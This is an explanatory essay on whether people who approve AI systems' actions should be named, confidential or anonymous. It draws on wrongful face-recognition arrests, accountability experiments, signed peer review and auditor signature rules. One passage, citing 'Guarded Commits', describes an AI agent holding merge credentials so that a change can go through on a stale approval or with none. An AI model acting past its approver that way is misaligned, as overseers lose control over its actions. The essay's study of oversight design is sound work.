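# Should the people who approve AI actions be named or anonymous?

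## What it means to put a name to an approval

Many AI systems stop before a consequential step and wait for a person to agree to it. An AI agent, which runs commands and changes files as well as answering questions, can show its user the next step and proceed only if the user approves. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where such agents run scientific computations under one of three settings. On "assist" the agent only proposes changes, and the user makes them. On "approve" it does the work itself but needs confirmation for every job it submits and for any change outside the user's own project folders. On "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. Police forces and immigration offices have a similar arrangement when software produces a finding and a staff member decides whether to act on it. The approver is the person who must consent before an AI system's proposed action or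 finding takes effect.

In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed a man on suspicion of check fraud after face recognition software matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. He is now suing the detective, alleging that the detective relied on the match alone, and in November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the department's own policy treats a match as a lead and never as an identification. A person was therefore supposed to assess the match before any arrest, and the lawsuit is about what the detective did at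 that step.

Anyone can now look up the detective's name. Other arrangements would have kept it from the press, the arrested man, or even the police chief.

### Who can learn the name

The level of disclosure is the set of people who can learn who the approver was. The five levels below run from most closed to most open, with the Kentucky arrest as the example.

1. Nobody. Several officers share one login, and the file says only that the department confirmed the match.
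2. The employer. An internal log ties the approval to one officer. The advice to companies in AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page of guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, is to log every oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the rationale and a timestamp.
3. A regulator or a court. An outside body can demand the name, but the arrested man and the newspapers cannot.
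4. The affected person. The man learns who approved his arrest.
5. The public.

A name can move up this ladder. The detective's name presumably began in a police file, then reached the man's lawyers, the court and the press. An employer who promises staff that their names will appear only in the internal log may not be able to keep that promise, because it depends on what courts and journalists do later.

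People also use four words for these arrangements almost interchangeably. An English case about government emails, unrelated to AI, helps to distinguish them. In the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for the Home Department & Anor v IAB* (2024), ministers wanted to black out the names of most civil servants below the senior grades in documents they had disclosed in a legal challenge over housing for asylum seekers.

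An approver is *anonymous* when nobody who could hold them to account can identify them. An officer whose chief knows their name is not anonymous, even if the newspapers don't know it. The officer's name is *confidential*, which means that a limited set of people know it and have a duty not to pass it on. Lawyers use confidentiality rings to share information this way. In a case about pandemic purchasing, a health department official argued that releasing names inside such a ring would let the claimants follow the evidence without exposing staff publicly.

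A *pseudonymous* approver acts under a stable label that is not their legal name. The ministers in the asylum housing case offered something like this, a list of ciphers to replace the blacked-out names. The High Court judge who first heard the dispute thought the ciphers laborious and prone to error. But unlike blacked-out names, ciphers let a reader see that the same official wrote two emails, and a record of conduct can build up under the label.

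An approver is *traceable* if an authorised body can work out from the record who they were, whether or not anyone else can. A pseudonymous approver is traceable if somebody keeps the key that links labels to names, and anonymous if nobody does. The question "named or anonymous?" therefore leaves out many of the options, such as an approver whom a court can identify but the public cannot.

Traceability also needs more than a name. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not show what she approved, which version of the rules applied, or how the action was then carried out. In the paper's example, Alice reviews an agent's change to a program on one screen, but the agent holds the credential for merging it, so the merge can go through on a stale approval or without any approval. Publishing Alice's name based on that log could therefore link her to a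 change she never saw.

### What naming is supposed to fix

An approval protects nobody if the approver would have approved anything. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems the machine doesn't flag. Rubber-stamping is approving without a review that could have changed the decision. The two often occur together but are different faults. A caseworker with a hundred files to clear may distrust the software and rubber-stamp its output anyway. A conscientious reviewer can spend an hour on a file and still rely too much on the software's answer.

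It isn't always obvious which fault occurred. In Fargo, North Dakota, an officer appears to have approved a woman's arrest for bank fraud based on a face match and a comparison with her driver's license photo and social media accounts, as Biometric Update reported. The officer did check, but a face search that goes wrong will tend to return someone who resembles the suspect, and comparing more photographs is a poor way to catch a lookalike. The woman, who lived in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota, spent more than five months in jail; the police later acknowledged "a few errors", according to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*.

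Sometimes an employer's own software makes it easier to approve a recommendation than to reject it. The UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that recommends immigration cases for action. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained internal documents on the tool, reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group's August 2025 complaint, which Computer Weekly covered, calls such features "design nudges". Both accounts could be true. The documents show that the tool makes accepting easier, but not how often officials accept a bad recommendation.

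The most familiar argument for naming approvers is that they will read the file before approving an action if they may later be held responsible for it.

Naming an approver also identifies someone who can explain the decision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "responsible". A person is answerable when others can properly ask them for their reasons, and blameworthy when they are a fitting target for resentment. Someone can be answerable without having done anything wrong. The paper is about people who set an agent's rules in advance, but the distinction also applies to people who click "approve". It matters here because much of the fear of being named is fear of blame, even though much of the value of naming comes from having someone explain the decision. The High Court judge in the asylum housing case said that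 outsiders can rarely work out from a chain of emails how officials reached a decision when they cannot see who wrote to whom.

Naming the approver also makes a decision easier to appeal. The arrested man in Kentucky is suing an individual, and such a suit eventually needs a name. Even a complaint that never reaches court goes better if the person who made the decision has to respond to it.

Finally, names make it possible to see patterns in one person's decisions. A single wrongful arrest is weak evidence of whether an officer is careless or unlucky. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) requires a monthly review of each use of the software and the outcome of the case. If those records also identify the officer, the commander who runs the review can notice when one person's matches repeatedly turn out to be wrong.

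These four benefits require different levels of disclosure. A pseudonym in the employer's log is enough to find patterns. A court can get an explanation from an approver whose name is kept confidential. An appeal may require the affected person to know the name. None of the four clearly requires publishing it, except to the extent that approvers check more carefully because strangers might be watching. Some laws require a name to be recorded regardless.

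### What naming can cost

The ministers' evidence in the asylum housing case covers the objections to naming officials well. A Home Office witness described an official, three grades below the senior civil service, who presents immigration appeals in court. An appellant learned his name, wrongly held him responsible for everything that followed from the decision, and sent him abuse until the department's lawyers threatened civil action and a referral to the police. A government lawyer received offensive messages from members of the public after somebody published the lawyer's correspondence. In the first incident, the harasser was the person affected by the decision and had faced the official at a hearing, so keeping the official's name out of the newspapers would not have helped.

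Scapegoating is blaming a person for a failure beyond what they could have known or prevented. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that companies which insert a human reviewer into an automated process give that reviewer the responsibility but keep the power. Clyde thinks the executives and engineers who designed the process should be accountable instead. Madeleine Elish calls an operator who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone". Publishing only the approver's name makes this worse, since it directs public anger at that person and leaves out everyone else involved. One remedy is a fuller record, such as the one proposed in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), in which banks, hospitals and ministries would write down who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it, and what the outcome was.

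A chilling effect is the loss of good decisions, reports or recruits because people fear the consequences of being identified. A senior official in the housing department predicted that civil servants would hesitate to raise concerns or give candid advice if their names might come out in litigation. The health department official in the pandemic case expected more trouble finding junior staff for emergency work, since many of those who might be named had volunteered.

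The harassment in this evidence happened, but the chilling effect is a prediction by witnesses for the side that wanted the names hidden. None of them counted the officials who had kept quiet or turned down a post. Doughty Street Chambers' *Anonymity of junior civil servants in judicial review proceedings* reports that the Court of Appeal robustly rejected routine redaction. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Identity matters* (2024) acknowledges that junior officials may now fear becoming targets, but adds that, on another view, redaction was never the right way to protect them.

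### A worked example

Approvers can become too cautious if they are named and too careless if they are anonymous. A toy model with invented numbers shows how the same calculation leads to both effects.

Suppose an AI system proposes an action that has a chance *p* of being harmful. If the approver says yes and harm follows, the approver expects to lose *H*, a figure that combines the chance that someone traces the approval with whatever happens next. If the approver refuses an action that was in fact harmless, they lose *r*: delay, complaints, a reputation for being difficult. Saying yes therefore costs *p* × *H* on average, and saying no costs (1 − *p*) × *r*. Yes is the cheaper answer whenever

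*p* < *r* / (*r* + *H*).

Suppose *r* is 1. For an anonymous approver, *H* is small but probably not zero, because people have consciences and names leak. If *H* is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or 67%, so this approver will approve some actions that are more likely than not to do harm. If *H* is 9 for a publicly named approver, the threshold falls to 10%, and the approver will refuse a proposal with an 11% risk even though 89 in every 100 such proposals are harmless. Now suppose a harmful action does 3 units of damage to society and refusing a harmless one does 1. The best threshold is then 1/4, or 25%, so the anonymous approver accepts too much risk and the named approver accepts too little.

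An approver who stood to lose exactly 3 would apply the right threshold. The algebra doesn't determine which level of disclosure produces that loss, and it could easily differ between workplaces. An internal log might be enough in a firm that reads its logs. The threshold also depends on what the approver loses by refusing. If every refusal requires a written justification, as with IPIC, and the approver loses 0.1 by writing one, the anonymous threshold rises from 67% to 73%.

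Suppose the approver no longer has to guess, because a check that takes 0.1 in time and effort always reveals whether an action is harmful. Without the check, both the named and the anonymous approver would approve a proposal with a 5% risk of harm. The named approver's expected loss from doing so is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so the check is worth the effort. The anonymous approver's expected loss is only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the check isn't worth it. Society's expected loss is 0.15, which is more than the check takes, so at this level of risk only the named approver does what is best for society.

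The same calculation works for any risk. Checking saves the approver the loss they would have borne by approving or refusing without checking.

| What the approver stands to lose (*H*) | With no check available, says yes below | Pays 0.1 for a perfect check between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (anonymous) | 67% | 20% and 90% |
| 3 (equal to society's cost) | 25% | 3.3% and 90% |
| 9 (publicly named) | 10% | 1.1% and 90% |

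When checking is easy, most of the named approver's excessive caution disappears. At a 15% risk they would have refused without checking, but now they check and approve the 85% of cases that are harmless. They still check needlessly between 1.1% and 3.3%. The anonymous approver skips every check between 3.3% and 20%, which seems the more serious error. But if the burden of checking is 1 instead of 0.1, the named approver never checks, because a check can benefit them by at most 0.9, and they go back to refusing everything above 10%. Whether naming produces care or mere refusal may depend less on the size of the threat than on whether the approver has a practical way to find out if an action is harmful.

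Approvers often don't carefully check what they approve. Time pressure makes every check harder to fit in. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour, and reading each one properly would defeat the purpose of having the agent. People's attention also drifts when they monitor automation for long.

The model also assumes that the approver knows *p* and that the check works. An approver with automation bias might put the risk at 1% when it is 5%. At *H* = 9, the check then appears to save 0.09, slightly too little to justify doing it, so even the publicly named approver skips it. A check can also be easy and carefully done but useless, as when an approver looks at a photograph a second time to rule out a lookalike.

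The model's largest omission is any limit on the approver's freedom to say yes or no. Clyde's example is the content moderator, who reviews posts for a social network. Software flags suspect posts, removes some at once and passes the others to a moderator. The moderator then ticks boxes for the company's removal policies, under pressure to go faster. For someone in that position, a larger *H* changes very little about what gets approved and mainly changes who bears the consequences when a decision turns out to be wrong.

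## Experiments on whether being identifiable makes people check more carefully

The calculation above is based on the assumption that people with more to lose will carry out an easy check. Psychologists have tested versions of this assumption since the early 1980s, usually by telling some participants that they will have to explain their decisions afterwards and seeing whether they decide better than the rest.

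Psychologists call the pressure to answer for one's decisions accountability. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers define it by who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Writing an approver's name in a log settles only who must answer, and the experimental results depend heavily on the other conditions.

### What kind of audience improves thinking

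In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces people's biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Accountability helps most when people learn about it before they decide, don't know their audience's views, and expect to be asked how they reached the decision. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He added that for accountability to help, people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they said earlier.

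The audience's views matter because people who know what their audience wants can simply supply it, whereas people who don't know have to imagine what a critic might say, and so look for weak points in their own reasoning. Timing matters because people who have already committed to a view tend to put their effort into defending it. Tetlock found in a 1983 experiment that accountability can also reduce the excess weight people give to whatever they hear first (summarised in Wilkins, 2019, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*). This bias is relevant to approvers, who often see the AI system's recommendation before anything else.

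Wilkins points out that outside the laboratory people usually know their audience, such as a manager or the voters. This is a problem for naming approvers. An approver can predict that a supervisor with a backlog will want the action approved, and that a reporter who calls after a wrongful arrest will ask why nobody stopped it. The reporter also calls only when something has gone wrong. An inspector who picks approvals at random, before anyone knows how they turned out, and asks for the reasoning would come much closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, and would need only the name in the employer's log.

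### Answering for the process or for the result

Process accountability means having to justify how one made a decision, while outcome accountability means being judged only on the result. For example, a police chief who wants officers to be more careful with face recognition matches could use outcome accountability and discipline any officer whose match leads to a wrongful arrest. Or the chief could use process accountability and have every officer explain to a sergeant, before the arrest, what evidence other than the match points to the suspect.

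Most of the experiments favour process accountability, which means having to justify how you made a decision rather than how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists studies in which it made people search for information more thoroughly and put less money into failing projects. It also improved the calibration of their probability estimates, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time.

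Psychologists offer two explanations for why outcome accountability does worse. One is that people threatened over results they only partly control may become so stressed that they think rigidly, whereas people who expect a defensible procedure to protect them stay calmer. The other is that telling people to be right doesn't tell them how, but the officer who has to satisfy the sergeant at least knows to look for a second piece of evidence.

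Outcome accountability also gives people a reason to manipulate the results they are judged on. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady earnings growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services. Similarly, an approver whose record lists only approvals that went wrong could protect it by refusing every difficult case.

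Process accountability probably has a smaller advantage in the workplace than in laboratory experiments. Patil and colleagues point out that experimenters rarely tell participants what a good process looks like, so they have to work out for themselves what they could defend. Employers usually write the process down. An approver who knows the checklist can complete it without thinking, and will follow a bad checklist as faithfully as a good one. Also, participants who answered for their process typically expected an interview, while some of those who answered for outcomes just got a bonus for accuracy, so some of the benefit may come from being treated with respect. Patil and colleagues think that even a change in tone, from "we ask that you explain" to "you will be required to explain", could matter.

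De Langhe and colleagues found in 2011 that outcome accountability sometimes does better. In their experiments, it hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that called for an overall impression. Approvers do both kinds of work. Comparing an account number with a list is analytical, but noticing that an agent's plan is odd may not be.

An approver who lets fewer harmful actions through may be checking better or just refusing more, which also affects how to read all the experiments that follow. In the worked example above, a bigger penalty made the approver refuse more without making them any better at spotting harm. Tetlock and Mellers likewise say that accountability may only change which errors forecasters make when they watch for nuclear weapons programmes. To find out whether people are checking better, an experimenter has to count the good proposals they refuse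 or observe whether they check.

### Students and pilots with an automated aid

Skitka's report for NASA, in *Automation*, gives an idea of how people perform without any special accountability. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to events. Half had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

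The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Such misses are omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did. Following them is a commission error, in which someone acts on a bad recommendation.

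The students underestimated the aid. They guessed that its recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. It seems that people can underestimate a machine's accuracy and still follow its recommendations.

The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. A student who reacted to pressure by ignoring the aid completely would have avoided both kinds of automation error but probably scored lower.

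In a 2000 study of simulated flights by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. They also verified the automated aid's recommendations more often, according to the summary in *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023). This suggests that the students were checking more and not merely becoming wary of the aid.

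The result was weaker among professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots trained on computerised cockpits fly airline-style scenarios, and the accountability the researchers imposed had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more. But the researchers found this by looking back through the data, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, without one causing the other. Professional pilots presumably already feel strongly responsible when they enter a simulator, so an extra instruction adds less. Most people who approve consequential AI actions at work probably resemble the pilots more than the students.

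Skitka's group also tested whether a second crew member would help. Kupfer and colleagues report that the two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Requiring two names on an approval may therefore help less than an organisation expects, at least if both people look at the same recommendation.

Accountability might matter more when the machine is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an aid that was right 80% of the time for some students and 60% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. People using an aid that is wrong four times in ten see its mistakes often enough to remember to check.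 It is harder to stay alert with a system that makes one serious mistake in a thousand approvals, and none of these experiments tested a system like that.

In 2019, Wilkins looked for earlier work on accountability and automation and found only two published experiments, the one from 2000 and the one by Shah and Bliss. In both, a researcher was present as an authority figure, so he ran a small study without one. Forty people played a simulation in which they shared resources with a computer agent. Wilkins told half of them that they would be interviewed afterward and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared, in their own scores and in the agent's scores, but not on the other eight measures, including how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Telling people that nobody is collecting data comes closer to real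 anonymity than most experiments do. However, the game gave players no bad recommendations to catch, so the result is more about cooperating with a machine than about checking it.

### A hiring dashboard

Kupfer and colleagues ran a test that looks much more like an office approval. They asked 93 people, nearly all students, to act as personnel managers. A dashboard rated ten applicants for a job, and each participant had up to ten minutes to choose the best five, then did the same for a second job. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

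One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning. The last group instead read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Told they were responsible | Warned about errors |
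|---|---|---|---|
| Said they checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 3.50 | 2.70 |
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |

The message about responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the group with basic instructions, and they chose no better. This fits poorly with Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, since the participants knew in advance that someone would ask about their reasoning. Perhaps the legal wording made the request sound like a compliance exercise, the kind of signal that Patil and colleagues worry about. Kupfer and colleagues suggest another reason: people in any experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them, so the comparison group may already have felt some responsibility.

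The study was also small. The responsible group opened 2.15 more detailed pages than the comparison group for the first job, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. The warning increased the number of pages opened by 6.9, which falls inside that interval. So the experiment found no statistically significant effect of responsibility, but it can't rule out one as large as the warning's.

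The warned group checked more than the comparison group on several measures and rated its own decisions more highly, but its decisions were no better. There was little room for improvement, because the comparison group already got more than four out of five right. Still, an employer who saw only the number of pages opened would have thought that the warning had improved the decisions.

### Feeling responsible with one button to press

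If pilots who feel accountable check more, it matters what makes an approver feel accountable. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times. Each time, the supervisor saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. The correct action was always available until the last round, when the researchers made the drone crash whatever the supervisor did.

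People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. A little real choice was apparently enough to make people feel responsible, so the AI system could remove most of the bad options without taking that feeling away.

Many approval screens, like the one-action version, show a single proposal that the user can accept or reject. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the first nine rounds, the AI system always left the right answer available, so this low rate isn't evidence of rubber-stamping. Faas and colleagues think people seldom rejected everything because doing so couldn't save the drone. An approver who can refuse a proposal but can't change it or ask for another may be in a similar position.

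The experiment measured people's feelings, not how carefully they checked. People in every group also answered questions about their reasons after each decision, so the results can't show the effect of having to explain oneself. The experiment does raise the possibility that an employer could put a name on every approval while designing a screen that makes the named person feel less responsible. The group with only one action also made the best decisions, since it could hardly choose a wrong one, so an employer who cares only about accuracy might reasonably question the need for an approver.

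Experiments with current AI advice suggest another limit on what incentives can do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people answered questions with or without access to AI advice that was usually wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to leave a question unanswered. When nothing was at stake, people with the advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so they must have given up some correct answers in favour of the AI's.

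When accuracy was rewarded, people asked for the advice less, answered more accurately and were somewhat more willing to say that they didn't know, though still far less willing than people who had no AI system to consult. A reward resembles outcome accountability, though it doesn't require people to explain themselves. The researchers did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere, so accuracy may have improved because people relied less on the AI system, not because they verified its advice. For an approver, admitting ignorance usually means passing the case to someone else, and these results suggest that a recommendation on the screen makes that less likely even when accuracy is rewarded.

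### Signed reviews at medical journals

The best randomised evidence on naming itself comes from medical journals, in trials that did not involve AI. Journal editors ask outside experts, called peer reviewers, to look for errors in someone else's manuscript and recommend whether to publish it, which is fairly close to what an approver does. The reviewers also do this as part of their normal work rather than in a short laboratory experiment.

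In traditional peer review, authors never learn who reviewed their paper, and journals call the reviewers anonymous. But the editor knows who they are and can stop using a careless one. In this report's terms, the reviewers' names are confidential and the reviewers are fully traceable. Trials of signed review therefore test what happens when more people learn a name the editor already knows.

van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, tested disclosure to the affected person. The *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) asked randomly chosen reviewers to let the authors know their identity. This had no important effect on the quality of the reviews, on the recommendations or on the time that reviewers took, according to the summary on the website of ASAPbio, a group that lists experiments in peer review. Reviewers whom the journal asked to reveal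 themselves were significantly more likely to decline the job.

After the BMJ began using signed reviews, another trial tested whether reviewers check more carefully when the public, and not just the paper's authors, might see their names. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers*, told some reviewers that their signed reports might appear on the journal's website beside the published paper. The trial included 471 reviewers, 541 authors and 12 editors, and again found no important difference in review quality. *Open peer review* (2011), a digest from the European association of science editors (EASE), reports that the prospect of publication may have reduced the number of willing reviewers and made each review take longer. The extra time may have gone into wording rather than finding errors, which should have raised the quality scores.

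The BMJ preferred open review anyway, on ethical grounds. This position is coherent because an author may deserve to know who reviewed their work even if naming reviewers doesn't improve their reviews, just as a person under arrest may deserve to know who approved the arrest.

In a more encouraging trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* in 2000, Walsh and colleagues found that signed reviews scored 5.5% higher for quality than unsigned ones. The signed reviews did better in particular on questions about the study's methods and how constructive the comments were, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*. The gain on methods is more relevant to approvers, because a constructive comment may only be polite. The overall gain was smaller than the 10% difference that the researchers had decided in advance would matter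 to an editor.

This result applies only to reviewers who were willing to sign. The journal asked 322 reviewers whether they would sign, and 245 (76%) agreed. It then randomised manuscripts among the reviewers who had agreed, so the comparison between signed and unsigned reviews is fair for that group. A journal that made signing compulsory would have to persuade or replace the other 24%. If those reviewers wrote vaguer reviews when they had to sign, or if the best of them left, the journal could lose more than it gained. An employer with a small pool of qualified approvers has the same problem.

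Refusals cause a different problem in the BMJ's 1999 trial, because more reviewers dropped out of the signed group than the other. Those who stayed in the signed group may have been unusually confident or unusually careful, and either trait could have hidden an effect that signing would have on other reviewers.

Evidence from outside the trials mildly favours signing but is easier to explain by other factors. *Retrospective analysis* found that reviews at a journal with signed reports scored about 5% higher than those at a sister journal without them, but one journal covered infectious diseases and the other microbiology. Thelwall found that signed reviews at one publisher were 15% longer on average, but signing was optional, so keen reviewers may have been more likely to sign. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of this literature, describes the measured effects of open peer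 review on quality as neutral to positive.

Journals can also publish the reasoning without the name. *The present and future of peer review* distinguishes signed reviews from "transparent review", in which a journal releases the reports and the editor's decision letters. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) examined 18,525 reviews at five journals before and during a pilot of transparent review. Publishing the reports did not significantly reduce people's willingness to review. This was not a randomised trial and can't be compared directly with the BMJ's, but it suggests that people may object less to having their reasons published than to being named. An employer or a regulator could likewise publish an approver's reasons and keep the name confidential.

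### The act of signing, and the missing public

A signature might also work by reminding people to be honest. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top, before answering, than at the bottom. Other researchers could not replicate the finding, and the journal retracted the paper, so it doesn't support the idea that moving the signature box on an approval screen will make approvers more careful.

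Only the BMJ's 2010 trial tested the effect of a public name. In the automation experiments, participants faced at most a conversation with a researcher about what they had done. They could not lose a job over a bad decision or receive abuse from strangers. Those experiments are therefore much better evidence about the effect of a manager reviewing the approval log than about the effect of a newspaper printing the approver's name. They may understate how carefully people check when their careers are at stake, and they can't measure how many people would refuse the work.

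The experiments were also short. The students in Skitka's experiment flew for a little over an hour, but an approver may accept sound recommendations for months before a bad one arrives. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts, or whether an employer would have to keep renewing it.

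## Auditors who must sign in their own name

Company auditing provides a longer test of naming approvers than an experiment does, with real careers at stake. An auditor examines a company's annual accounts and reports whether they give a fair picture of its finances. At an accounting firm, a team does most of the work, and the engagement partner, the senior accountant in charge, approves the result. The partner can't recheck every invoice, just as a person who approves an AI agent's work usually can't repeat it. Several countries have switched from naming only the firm on the report to naming the partner as well, so researchers can compare audits from before and after the change.

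Auditing differs from most AI approvals in important ways. A partner signs relatively few reports a year, after weeks of work, and decides what the team should test. Partners were also traceable before the law changed, since their firms knew who had led each audit and regulators could easily find out. The naming rules therefore show what happens when the public learns a name that the employer already has, much like the trials of signed peer review.

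### From the firm's name to the partner's

In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 introduced this requirement for audits carried out by firms. The official notes on *Section 503* explain that the partner in charge, whom the Act calls the senior statutory auditor, must sign in their own name on the firm's behalf. The requirement implements an EU directive and applies to financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Another section of the Act, *Senior statutory auditor*, provides that signing the report doesn't expose the partner to any civil liability they wouldn't otherwise have.

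The United States took longer and ended up with something weaker. A Treasury advisory committee suggested a signature in 2008, according to *Disclosure of Engagement Partner and Certain Other Participants*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. The PCAOB raised the idea of requiring a signature in 2009, then proposed in 2011 to print the partner's name in the report without one. In 2015 it settled on Rule 3211, which lets firms choose whether to name the partner in the report. For every report since 31 January 2017, the firm has had to name the partner on a separate public document, Form AP, within 35 days of the report first appearing in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The partner still signs the report with the firm's name. Form AP also includes a Partner ID, according to the approval order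 published by GPO, the government's printing office. Investors can therefore look up the other public companies whose audits the same partner led.

The argument behind this compromise was mostly about liability. US law lets investors sue over false statements in a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells securities to the public. Firms feared that a partner whose name appeared in the audit report would count as an "expert" who had certified part of that document, and would face personal lawsuits as a result, as Posner reports in *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*. Parker Poe's *New auditor disclosures and filing requirements* (2016) adds that commenters also worried about suits for securities fraud. The accounting firm PwC warned that partners with such fears would become less willing to make the judgments an audit depends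 on, which would raise costs without improving quality, according to Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*

Firms also said that a signature would add nothing because partners already cared about their reputations and answered to internal reviewers and the PCAOB. This is somewhat at odds with the warning that being named would scare partners into being too cautious. The claims could both be true if partners put the extra effort into protecting themselves rather than finding errors.

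One large firm objected that lawyers might connect a partner's name with other public information. Investors wanted the names so that they could make similar connections and see whether a partner had led audits that later went wrong. Another large firm would accept naming if regulators dealt with the liability problem, and suggested naming the firm's leaders too, so that readers wouldn't think one partner had produced the audit alone. Rule 3211 does not require firms to name their leaders. An employer that publishes the names of people who approve AI actions could easily name its leaders too, which would address part of the worry about scapegoating.

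The PCAOB chose the separate form to ease the liability concerns, according to its *Transparency Fact Sheet* (2015). Most firms then dropped their opposition, though KPMG still doubted that the form would make partners feel more accountable. The Council of Institutional Investors, which had wanted a signature, was disappointed. In the worked example's terms, the form adds to what a partner stands to lose (*H*) mainly through reputation, because the PCAOB deliberately avoided most of the added legal risk.

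### How to tell whether an audit was any good

Researchers can't watch a partner read the file, so they infer how strict the audit was from the accounts the partner approved, mostly using three measures.

Abnormal accruals are the most common measure. Profit differs from cash. A shop that sells goods on credit in December records the revenue at once, even if the customer pays in January. Accountants call such differences accruals, and many of them depend on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. If a company reports a profit of £10 million but its operations brought in only £6 million of cash, its accruals are £4 million. Researchers use data on other companies in the same industry and year to predict what the company's accruals should have been, given its sales growth and its property and equipment. If they predict £3 million, the other £1 million is abnormal.

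A large abnormal figure may mean that managers manipulated the profit and the auditor let them, or that the company gave a big customer longer to pay. Liu (2020), in *Real and accrual-based earnings management*, acknowledges that such measures are noisy and may reflect normal business.

Researchers also count companies that barely meet an earnings target, for example by beating analysts' forecast by a cent or less. An unusually high number suggests that managers adjusted the figures. But some companies narrowly meet a target by luck, and managers can also reach one by cutting the research budget, which an auditor cannot stop.

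Audit fees are even harder to interpret, because a higher fee may pay for more checking, for procedures that protect the partner without finding errors, or for the extra risk. Most studies therefore treat fees as the cost of a naming rule.

A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts that its auditor had approved, is much better evidence of a bad audit, but it comes late. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, companies announced restatements an average of 786 days after the start of the misstated period, so the researchers could not use them to judge the rule's first year. A rise in restatements can also be a good sign, if auditors have started to catch old mistakes.

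### Conflicting results from the UK

*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared UK companies' accounts in the last year before the signature rule with those in the first year after it. Abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts. Fees also rose significantly, as one would expect if partners checked more carefully and charged for the extra work.

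But the last year without signatures, 2008 to 2009, fell during the financial crisis, and the first year with them was 2009 to 2010. A company that wrote off bad debts during the crisis and then had a calmer year could show lower abnormal accruals no matter who signed the report.

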